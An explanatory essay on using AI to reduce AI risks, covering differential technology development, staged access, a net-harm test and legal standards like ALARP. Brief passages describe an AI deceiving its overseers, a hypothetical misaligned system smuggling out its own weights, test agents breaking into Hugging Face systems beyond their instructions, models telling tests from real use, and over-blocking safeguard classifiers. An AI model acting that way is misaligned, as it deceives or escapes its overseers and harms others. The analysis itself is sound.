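# Using AI to reduce the risks that AI creates

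## What the proposal is and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some attacks, accidents and deceptions easier, but people can also use it to prevent them. The proposal is that governments, companies and funders should identify the preventive uses and speed them up instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Above all, supporters want each protection working before the matching danger has spread.

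The clearest example comes from software. Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into computers. Before selling it, the company lends it to the maintainers of the world's most widely used programs, who run it on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. By the time a criminal gets a comparable model some months later, the maintainers will have already fixed many of the flaws it would have found. Lending out the model is a protective use of AI, meaning a use intended to lower a risk, whether or not it succeeds. Much of the debate is about how often such uses succeed.

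### Some terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that someone can abuse. A famous example is Heartbleed, which researchers made public in 2014. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many websites used, failed to check the length of a certain request, so a stranger could request more data than a server should send and receive pieces of its memory, including passwords. An *exploit* is the code that abuses the flaw. A *patch* is the change to the program that repairs it. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and some owners never do.

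An international register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and each entry is called a *CVE* (Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160). A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting when it becomes public, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and left to work in a loop. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, without a person approving each one. A chatbot can explain a flaw to a programmer, while an agent can search for the flaw, write an exploit, run it, and revise it until it works. An agent can also write and test the patch, which makes it *dual-use*, meaning that it can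 serve both protection and attack.

### The risks at issue

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applied that label to AI as a whole. The paper, which had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, sorted attacks by the kind of security they threaten. Attacks on digital security include automated hacking, voice imitation, and spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to one victim. Attacks on physical security include using drones and other machines as weapons, and tampering with other people's machines, for instance to make a driverless car crash. Attacks on political security include mass surveillance, tailored propaganda and faked video.

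In all of these, AI mostly reduces the work an attack takes. A fraudster working by hand can send one crude message to a million people or a careful one to a few dozen. With a language model, the careful messages take almost no effort either. Brundage and colleagues expected easier attacks to bring in more attackers, who would strike more often and at more targets. They also expected attacks that no human team could carry out, such as a swarm of thousands of very small drones. They warned that defenders who install AI systems also introduce flaws that attackers can exploit, which counts against the proposal itself.

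They did not say whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, and focused on the attacks they thought likely if nobody built adequate defences. One of the topics they wanted researchers to take up was "coordinated use of AI for public-good security", an early form of the proposal.

Their survey has a deliberate gap. They dealt only with people who mean harm, and left out both accidents and races between companies or states. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, work with a wider scheme. They wrote the paper at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their scheme separates cases by who, if anyone, is the adversary:

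- In *misuse*, a person instructs the AI system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station.
- In *mistakes*, which are accidents in the ordinary sense, nobody intends the harm. An agent running a power grid lacks the information that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout.
- In *misalignment*, the AI system itself acts against its developer's intentions, and does so knowingly. An example would be a system that gives its overseers convincing answers which it has the information to recognise as false. The authors use "knowingly" very broadly, so that even a bias left over from training can count.

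A fourth heading, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. An example would be a race in which every company cuts back its safety work for fear of falling behind the others.

Each adversary calls for a different protective use of AI. Against misuse, defenders can keep dangerous abilities away from the user or make the user's targets harder to hurt. Against misalignment, they need supervision. Shah and colleagues doubt that people alone can supervise systems more able than themselves, so they plan to have AI do part of the supervising. Ordinary engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, can address mistakes, so they think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and they set it aside. They acknowledge that these categories can overlap. For example, a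 misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

### From siege defence to frontier models

The idea behind the proposal is far older than computers. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg finds a forerunner in China's Warring States period. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

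The modern version dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, called for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He named this differential technological development, though some later writers say "technology development". He argued that somebody will probably build a technology with large commercial potential even if it is banned, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of the ban could end humanity. But he thought people have some power over the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He counted a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries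 got it first.

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it could shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people would put it on the list today. He also points out that many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought a shield against nuclear missiles, though it looks purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, since the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom wanted to promote surveillance because it helps to enforce rules, but Nielsen expects it to add to risk unless someone designs it very differently.

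Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. That seems right, and it is consistent with the original definition, half of which is about slowing dangerous technology. The word "defensive" is a more serious problem, because we learn very little from calling a technology defensive until someone has worked out how the other side will respond.

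In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) applied the idea to weapons, where campaigners were calling for prohibition. They proposed "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, a weapon function that can only call off a strike, and objected that a complete ban on AI in weapons could block it.

By 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues had stated the general idea more neatly. Their paper, on which Sandberg draws, describes "risk-reducing interactions between technologies" that people can exploit by changing which technology comes first. Sandberg sorts the helpful technologies by how they work. Some alter the dangerous thing itself, like the coded locks that the United States began to fit to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others reduce the harm without changing the dangerous thing. For example, engineers are preparing encryption that will withstand quantum computers before anyone has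 one able to break current encryption. A third group replaces the dangerous thing, as clean energy replaces coal. The nuclear locks also show how adding protection late can go wrong. The armed forces resented them and delayed their installation for years, and someone may have set the codes to all zeros.

The idea reached a wider public in November 2023 through *My techno-optimism*, an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The essay responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but he thought AI was different enough from other technologies to deserve unusual care. He named his position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

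The new element in Buterin's proposal was decentralisation. Bostrom had been willing to strengthen whoever enforces the rules, through surveillance if necessary. Buterin wanted protections that do not give more power to a central authority, which rules out some of the most obvious ones. A year later, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) listed the fields as biological, physical, cyber and information defence, and added neurotechnology. It reported progress including open-source vaccines, growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to one another's posts. Little of this is AI technology. Buterin's programme was for technology in general, and AI was one of the reasons for it.

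Two papers from the spring of 2025 proposed using AI to reduce the risks that AI creates. Shah and colleagues first describe how a developer can control its own model by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring it for misuse, restricting who may use it, and guarding it against theft. They then add "societal readiness mitigations", which use AI to strengthen society's defenses rather than to control the model. The aim is to ensure that causing severe harm still takes a lot of money and skill, even with AI's help.

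They give examples for three fields. In software, a developer could work with power companies to patch their systems, or reduce false alarms from intrusion detection tools. In biology, laboratories could sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for fragments whose numbers are growing almost exponentially, an early sign of an epidemic. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which identifies AI-generated content, could help counter deception, as could something like community notes for the entire internet.

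The proposal was new in coming from researchers at a company that builds frontier models, who counted hardening other people's defences among the measures against misuse of such models. They commit to little, though. The passage mostly lists things that someone could do and gives no test, budget or responsible party, while they discuss controls on the model itself at length.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), published with the research organisation Forethought, lists AI applications to speed up: tools that help people foresee problems, tools that help rivals reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them, and tools that address a specific risk, such as monitoring for dangerous pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could determine whether the protection or the threat arrives first.

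In 2026 the order of arrival became a decision about who would get a single product first. In April Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software maintainers a frontier model with unusual hacking ability while keeping it from the general public. This is *staged access*, in which vetted defenders get a capable model before the public does, or instead of the public. In July agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was a case of AI systems acting outside their instructions, with no criminals involved, and the agents used the same sort of ability that Anthropic had made available to defenders three months earlier.

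## What makes a use of AI risk-minimising

Since a protective use of AI counts as one even when it fails, describing results takes two stricter terms.

A *risk-reducing* use is a protective use that lowers total expected harm, including harm from the tool itself, compared with the *baseline* of what would realistically happen without the use. A *risk-minimising* use is a risk-reducing use that lowers expected harm at least as much as any feasible alternative, including not using AI at all. Many tools probably reduce risk without minimising it, since sellers have good reason to compare their tools with doing nothing.

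Expected harm is the sum of the sizes of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Safety engineers think about risk in much the same way. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) uses a definition of risk from an international standard, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

### The net-harm test

Once a protective tool is in place, the sum looks like this:

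total harm = remaining harm + tool harm + displaced harm

Remaining harm is the harm the threat still causes despite the tool. Tool harm comes from the tool's own failure or theft, as when an intruder takes over the program that guards a network. Displaced harm is harm the tool shifts to somebody else, as when a burglar alarm sends a burglar next door. A use of AI reduces risk if the total of these three harms is below the baseline. It minimises risk if it also has no feasible alternative with a lower total.

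Displaced harm is easy to forget because it doesn't fall on the person who pays for the protection. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its inspectors the example of an extractor fan that protects workers by pumping fumes outside, where the public breathes them. HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers.

HSE has a different rule when the protection creates a new kind of hazard. Builders fix boards to scaffolding to protect pedestrians from falling objects, but somebody has to climb up to install them. HSE wants the employer to control the climbers' risk separately, and to drop the boards if that risk is still greater than the risk to pedestrians after proper controls. The net-harm test combines everything into one total. This is simpler, but a large benefit to one group can hide a serious harm to another, so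 the separate figures are worth asking for as well.

Suppose a company keeps old customer records on a server connected to the internet. Criminals attack it 100 times a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the company £1 million, so the baseline loss is £10 million a year. The company considers an AI tool that monitors the server and blocks suspicious logins.

- The tool cuts the success rate to 6%, which leaves £6 million of remaining harm.
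- It needs deep access to the company's systems, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone compromises it, at a cost of £50 million. That adds £0.5 million of tool harm.
- Some of the attackers it blocks go on to do £1 million of damage at other firms.

The total is £7.5 million, so the tool reduces risk. But suppose the company could take the server offline and have staff fetch old records by hand. If that leaves £5 million of expected harm, at a cost the company can accept, using the tool does not minimise risk.

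The company's own accounts would overstate the tool's benefit because other firms pay for the displaced attacks. The accounts would show losses falling from £10 million to £6.5 million.

The choice of baseline can mislead too. Suppose criminals get better models next year and attack 200 times, which raises the baseline to £20 million. If displaced harm also doubles, the total with the tool is £14.5 million. That looks like a failure against this year's baseline of £10 million, although the tool is preventing more harm than before. HSE tells inspectors to measure risk reduction from the present situation. That works for a factory roof, but a baseline set this way goes out of date quickly when the threat is growing. The opposite mistake is to accept a vendor's frightening forecast as the baseline, which makes almost any product seem to reduce risk.

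### How this differs from safe, beneficial and defensive AI

Calling an AI system safe describes the system itself. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to its surroundings, and "security" to mean protecting the system from malicious outsiders. In the net-harm test, both mostly affect tool harm. A spelling checker can be perfectly safe and secure without noticeably lowering any risk. An agent that finds software flaws may be dangerous to own and still reduce risk, provided that maintainers fix enough of the flaws it finds.

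"Beneficial AI" is a broader idea than risk-minimising AI because it includes every kind of benefit. A model that helps to design better batteries benefits people without preventing an attack or an accident. The net-harm test leaves such benefits out of the sum, but losing them can affect whether an alternative is feasible. For example, the feasibility of taking a system offline depends partly on whether doing so would deprive people of a service they value.

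Calling a technology "defensive" describes its purpose but doesn't settle whether it makes the world safer, as the argument over Reagan's missile shield showed.

To be risk-minimising, a use of AI has to leave less risk than the alternatives, including restraint in development (delaying a system or not building it). If a developer shows only that releasing a model with safeguards does less harm than releasing it without them, the comparison leaves out the option of not releasing it. How much restraint achieves also depends on the baseline. If a rival will release a similar model next month, holding back may prevent only a month's worth of harm.

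### What "minimise" means in law

British employers have to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case, from 1949, was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner could leave a risk in place only if the money, time or trouble needed to avert it was grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. There is no formula for the cases in between.

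This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure has to be worth at least what it costs. Under ALARP, an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves. In the invented example, taking the server offline prevents £5 million of harm a year. If it cost £6 million in lost working time, it would fail a cost-benefit test, but an ALARP rule might still require it. The company couldn't argue that it can't afford the measure either, because HSE ignores an employer's ability to pay.

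ALARP is the legal standard closest to the definition of a risk-minimising use. If several options pass the cost test, HSE expects the employer to take whichever leaves the least risk, and won't accept a less protective one because it is much cheaper. ALARP also gives "feasible" some content, and it doesn't demand zero risk. The UK defence secretary's policy statement, which appears in the Ministry of Defence slides *Journey to ALARP* (2019), requires the ministry to "minimise" deaths and injuries and, in the same sentence, to reduce risks to the ALARP level. Read together, these requirements mean that the ministry must aim to minimise deaths and injuries but may stop once risks reach the ALARP level.

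European lawmakers argued over the same stopping point when they wrote Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted the same words as ruling out economic considerations. Some consultants responded by telling manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which let providers weigh costs openly and required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

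The final wording is a compromise. The July 2026 text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, will require providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. That sentence omits the Parliament's word "reasonably", but the article covers only risks that providers can reasonably address through design or technical information. The article uses the word "minimising" once, next to the phrase "an appropriate balance".

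Article 9 is mostly about tool harm. A provider could comply without showing that its system lowers any outside threat, or that it works better than a method without AI. Unlike the net-harm test, though, Article 9 limits how much risk can remain. Schuett, working from the draft, concludes that a provider who can't reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level must stop developing and deploying the system, though he concedes that the article doesn't say so explicitly. If the system is a protective tool, stopping may leave people exposed to a threat that is worse than the tool.

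Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid, "and in any event" to minimise, incidental harm to civilians, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out in a 2020 paper. A separate rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the ICRC calls that prohibition absolute. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by an international group of experts to the law of cyber warfare, the duty to minimise applies even if the expected harm is not excessive. So a commander can comply with the rule against excessive harm and still break the law by ignoring a feasible way to hit the same target with less harm to civilians. Risk-reducing uses of AI differ from risk-minimising ones in much the same way.

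American surveillance law uses "minimization" in a different sense. The U.S. Code (2009) defines minimization procedures as rules designed to "minimize the acquisition and retention, and prohibit the dissemination" of certain information about Americans. They matter for programmes such as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies target foreigners abroad and collect some Americans' messages in the process. According to a US government explainer, *Minimizing United States Person Information Under FISA Section 702*, agencies may generally keep material that nobody has reviewed for only five years, and may share information about Americans only for limited reasons. These rules minimise the amount of data held, so an agency could follow them fully even if its surveillance prevented no harm. They do help with one part of tool harm, since nobody can steal records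 that the agency has already deleted.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI agent finds software flaws and also writes exploits for them. A working exploit proves to a busy maintainer that a flaw is real and worth fixing soon, but it is also what a thief would most like to steal. If the agent finds 100 flaws, the maintainers repair 90 and the list then leaks, the other 10 are more dangerous than they were before anyone found them, because each now comes with a working exploit. Whether this use reduces risk depends on how quickly the maintainers work and how well they guard the list. But if the agent would do almost as well with exploit-writing switched off, or with exploits that run only on a sealed test machine, the unrestricted version isn't risk-minimising, even if it does more good than harm.

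Mass surveillance is a harder case for the definition. A government might argue that AI will soon let small groups build biological weapons, and that it must therefore have a model read everybody's private messages. The programme might stop an attack, which would reduce remaining harm, perhaps by a great deal. Tool harm would include false accusations, theft of the stored messages, and the risk that a later government uses them against its opponents. But people would lose their privacy even if everything worked as planned, and there is no agreed way to weigh lost privacy against prevented deaths, so an official who chooses the weighting can reach any conclusion.

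The European Commission's text of Article 9 lists risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to health and safety, but gives no rule for trading one against another. It seems better to follow the law of war and treat some rights as limits that a favourable total can't justify violating. This has to be added to the definition, because the sum alone would justify a surveillance state if the threat were large enough. In practice, a narrower measure such as checking orders placed with DNA manufacturers might work better than mass surveillance anyway, but that depends on the facts.

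A safeguard classifier is a model that reads requests to another model, or its answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can do harm by blocking the wrong people. Suppose a hospital's security team asks for an exploit to test its own network, and the classifier blocks the request because it looks just like a criminal's. The flaw stays open, and any attack that follows should be counted when assessing whether the classifier reduces risk overall. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe a similar problem with an electrosurgical unit, a device used in operations. Lowering its power below the effective level makes it less dangerous but also stops it from doing its job, so the balance of benefit and risk gets worse.

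Attackers and defenders also react differently to a refusal. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that safety training and filters reduced accidental harm from language models, but that adversaries could easily get around the training and that filters were vulnerable too. If determined criminals get through while honest defenders give up or move to a less guarded model, a filter could raise total harm. The natural alternative is the same filter with an exemption for vetted defenders, though the exemption adds some tool harm because criminals will try to pass the vetting.

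The last case is a defence that sends attackers to weaker targets. In the invented example, displaced harm was £1 million. If it were £3.5 million, the total with the tool would be £10 million, the same as the baseline, because the tool would only move £3.5 million of harm from the company to others. Total harm could even rise, because a criminal who gives up on a bank may try a small clinic, where a locked computer stops treatment. But not every blocked attacker moves on, since finding a new target takes time and some will quit. How much harm a defence displaces also depends on what it protects. A patch to a program that thousands of companies use protects every company that installs it, whereas a guard on one company's server leaves its neighbours as exposed as before. This is a reason to prefer the shared patch when both are available.

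### Burden of proof and uncertainty

Under ALARP, the burden of proof falls on the employer who wants to skip a safety measure. Applying this rule directly to protective AI would be a mistake, because vendors describe their protective tools as safety measures and the presumption would help them sell dangerous ones. The presumption makes sense for handrails because a handrail can't do much damage. If an AI tool could do serious harm when it fails or is stolen, whoever wants to deploy it should have to show that total harm will be below the baseline. They will also usually have the best access to the test results. Once they have shown this, the ALARP presumption can apply as usual, and anyone who wants to use the AI tool instead of a safer alternative should have to show that the alternative's cost is grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit.

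One objection is that requiring proof will delay protection, while attackers don't have to prove anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The best response is probably to demand more proof where more could go wrong. HSE already asks for more rigorous arguments as the initial risk rises, and Schuett suggests that providers should work harder to foresee a risk the greater its potential impact. A tool that puts warning labels on suspicious emails can be introduced after a short trial because it is easy to remove, but an agent that controls a power grid needs a much stronger case.

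The chance that someone compromises the tool is usually the hardest figure in the sum to estimate. For accidents, past records often give reasonable probabilities. But Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by accident one time in a million may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. A tool with a clean record may not have attracted a skilled attacker yet. They say this is why security specialists tend to plan for the worst case. Taken literally, that approach would rule out nearly every use. In the invented example, the total is £57 million if compromise is treated as certain. It's more useful to ask what a capable attacker could realistically do to the tool, and to give a range.

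Laboratory tests won't always narrow the range. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Rare disasters may also deserve extra weight. HSE gives it to accidents that kill many people at once, on the grounds that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. Whoever runs the test should fix the pass mark in advance, as Article 9 will require for high-risk systems, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose a threshold that the tool has already met.

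Suppose the company's experts can only narrow the yearly chance of a compromise to between 0.2% and 10%. Total harm with the tool is then between £7.1 million and £12 million, and it exceeds the £10 million baseline if the chance is above 6%. Nobody could honestly promise that the tool reduces risk, but the company can still make its decision. Even with no chance of a compromise, total harm with the tool would be £7 million, so taking the server offline is the better choice if it leaves less harm than that and the cost is acceptable.

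## The argument for pursuing such uses deliberately

The net-harm test judges one protective use at a time. A government or funder that wants to go looking for such uses, and to pay for them before the market does, needs a broader argument. It has five premises:

1. AI creates serious risks that restraint alone will not remove.
2. Some uses of AI reduce those risks.
3. Markets supply these uses too late or too thinly.
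4. It matters whether the threat or the protection arrives first.
5. People can speed up protection without speeding up the threat as much.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the fullest version of this argument. They write about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, though most of their reasoning also applies to smaller dangers. They think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such uses of AI, and that the right share could later exceed half.

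### Why restraint alone is not enough

Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that none had worked completely. Bans work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. Armies had little interest in blinding laser weapons, for example, and states have largely supported the 1995 protocol against them. In the 1990s the US government also tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but mostly failed because code is easy to send across borders.

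AI has features of both cases. Training a frontier model takes data centres that are hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that people can copy, and demand for it is huge.

The risk also grows with the number of developers, because of what Sandberg calls the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one developer can release a technology to the whole world, whoever most overestimates its safety decides whether it is released. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system fit for release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 50 developers, it is above 99%.

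Nielsen thinks restraint can do more than this suggests. ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has used that position to restrict sales to China since 2018. He guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up with ASML. Opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, though they never won a general ban.

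These are good reasons to value restraint, but the premise is only that restraint leaves some risk. Control over chip-making machines does nothing about models that people have already copied. Voluntary restraint has been weaker still. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI training, but six months later people were calling it the pause that wasn't, according to *Cyber attacks?*, a 2026 commentary in Down To Earth.

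### Which uses would help

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up three groups of applications, one of which helps people understand what is coming. If a forecasting system had a long public record of being right, for instance, rival governments might accept its predictions and stop arguing from different expectations. The group also includes fact-checking tools and, more ambitiously, AI that helps people with hard moral and philosophical questions.

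Another group of uses helps people coordinate. Negotiations often fail because there are too many parties, too little time, or facts that the sides won't share with each other. An AI negotiator could read both sides' secrets and propose a deal without revealing anything else. An AI arms inspector could in principle report violations at a weapons site without leaking unrelated military information.

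The remaining group targets specific risks. It includes automated safety research, which could let safety techniques keep up with more complex models, and better information security, which makes models harder to steal. It also includes systems that screen for dangerous viruses or detect their spread.

The paper acknowledges that coordination tools could backfire. A clique could use them to take power and keep it. A tool that makes promises binding also makes threats binding, so it could help extortionists. It could also commit humanity to a choice it later regrets.

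Nielsen goes further and questions whether anyone can sort technologies into safe and dangerous ones. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack deters war, but it requires weapons that could destroy another country. Vaccines protect people from disease, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then spread the disease among the enemy. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or let companies and governments influence people's thoughts. Some people regard geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as protection against global warming, while Bostrom used it as an example of a technology that should not be developed in forms one person could deploy. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether such a technology is safe, but disagree about the answer.

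Experts have also failed to predict the military effects of new technology, even when they had strong reasons to get them right. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they had decided it had no military value. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber.

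Still, Nielsen accepts that the sorting is often fairly clear for technologies that already exist, such as flame-retardant building materials. He finds the long-run effects of new technologies harder to judge. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. He favours protections that act directly on the problem and people can evaluate by criteria few would dispute.

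By those standards, the second premise is much stronger for some applications than for others. A company can test a DNA screening system by sending it disguised orders and counting how many it misses, but there is no agreed way to grade an AI system's answers in moral philosophy. Particular uses are also easier to judge than whole technologies. Vaccines as a whole may be impossible to classify permanently, but a programme that offers a vaccine to everybody is easy to distinguish from one that supports a biological attack. Uses also change, so Nielsen's advice to repeat the evaluation regularly, with independent evaluators from different backgrounds, is worth following even for the easy cases.

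### What markets leave out

Markets are good at providing some kinds of safety. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. He calls this feedback a "safety loop". It works when customers bear the danger themselves and can see it, but works badly when the harm falls on strangers, takes years to appear or is hard to measure. Refrigerators that used CFCs were safer for the households that bought them than older ones that used ammonia, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer for everybody. A household that paid extra to avoid CFCs would have received almost none of the benefit.

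In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar contrast within AI, between self-driving cars and social media. Waymo put its cars on the road cautiously and has done well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. People know whom to blame when a driverless car crashes, but it is much harder to trace a social harm to the algorithm that chooses what people see online. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety as a result.

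Companies also have more reason to pay for some kinds of protective AI than for others. A bank will pay for AI that guards its own accounts, but it has far less reason to pay for repairs to a free program that thousands of other companies also use, or for early warning of an epidemic.

A funder who steps in may still achieve little, for several reasons listed in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The funder might pay for work that a company was about to do anyway, or build something by hand that better AI will make cheap to build a year later. A new kind of model might also make the approach obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

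The suggested remedy is to pick applications with few paying customers, or work that automation will reach late, such as biological experiments, which can't run faster than the organisms grow. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect deliberate effort to speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years.

### What a few months are worth

An invented example shows how much the small speed-ups that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope for could matter. Suppose a new AI capability lets criminals cause a disaster, and the chance of one is 2% each month until there is protection against the threat. The chance of getting through *n* unprotected months safely is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Without special effort, the protection arrives six months after the threat. A funder can pay to have it three months sooner, but the work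 might also help the criminals and bring the threat forward.

| What the funder's push does | Months without protection | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 6 | 11.4% |
| Protection comes 3 months sooner | 3 | 5.9% |
| Protection 3 months sooner, threat 1 month sooner | 4 | 7.8% |
| Protection 3 months sooner, threat 3 months sooner | 6 | 11.4% |
| Protection 3 months sooner, threat 4 months sooner | 7 | 13.2% |

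A push that moves both dates three months earlier leaves the risk unchanged and removes three safe months at the beginning, when people could have prepared in other ways.

The example assumes the best case, in which the danger ends on the day the protection arrives. Many protections only reduce the danger, because attackers adapt and the same AI may help them as much as it helps defenders. If the protection halves the monthly risk, getting it three months sooner reduces the chance of disaster over the six months from 11.4% to 8.7%.

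A protection also does no good until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technologies spread through society over decades, since organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. If hospitals take five years to install a security tool, it hardly matters whether its inventors finish in March or June. This is a serious objection to funding inventions alone, and it means that a funder could save more time by helping the hospitals install the tool than by helping the inventors.

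### Speeding up protection

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up a chosen application. The first is data, including methods for scoring a model's work. Someone who wants AI that catches bad decisions could collect records of past mistakes for it to learn from. A good benchmark (a standard test of performance) can help even more, because developers compete to do well on it and can use it for automated training.

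The second lever is work on a model after its main training, which includes fine-tuning it for a task and building *scaffolding*, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it could still be worth doing if it covers a critical period. In the timing example, scaffolding that was useful for only three months would still have been worth building if those were the months without protection.

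The third lever is computing power. As AI does more of the research, a field's progress will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets, so a funder could try to persuade companies and governments to reserve some for protective work. The fourth lever is removing barriers to adoption, for instance by designing a better interface, adding privacy protections that cautious users insist on, or preparing public agencies to use a tool as soon as it works.

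Some historical evidence suggests that technologies can be deliberately accelerated. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, though he calls them bad examples because a superpower in an arms race was paying. Solar power is a better example. Governments and companies kept investing in it while it was uncompetitive, and the price per module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total shipments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer no comparable measurement for an AI application, so this part of their case still rests on reasoning and analogy.

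*Spillover* is progress on a protective tool that also advances dangerous capabilities. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some past work on AI safety has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. Forethought answers that spillover varies a lot. A negotiation tool is far from the core of AI research and would affect the pace of AI mainly by creating excitement, which attracts investment, and by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which slows it down. Both effects are probably small. Spillover is a greater concern for automated research, because methods that automate one field may help automate others. In such cases, the reply is to weigh the benefit of having the tool early against the extra time people would get by not building it.

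That is the right comparison, but nobody can yet reliably measure either side of it. Funders can still choose projects with less spillover. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend benchmarks that improve the target task and little else. The adoption lever should be safer than the others because it doesn't have to make any model more capable.

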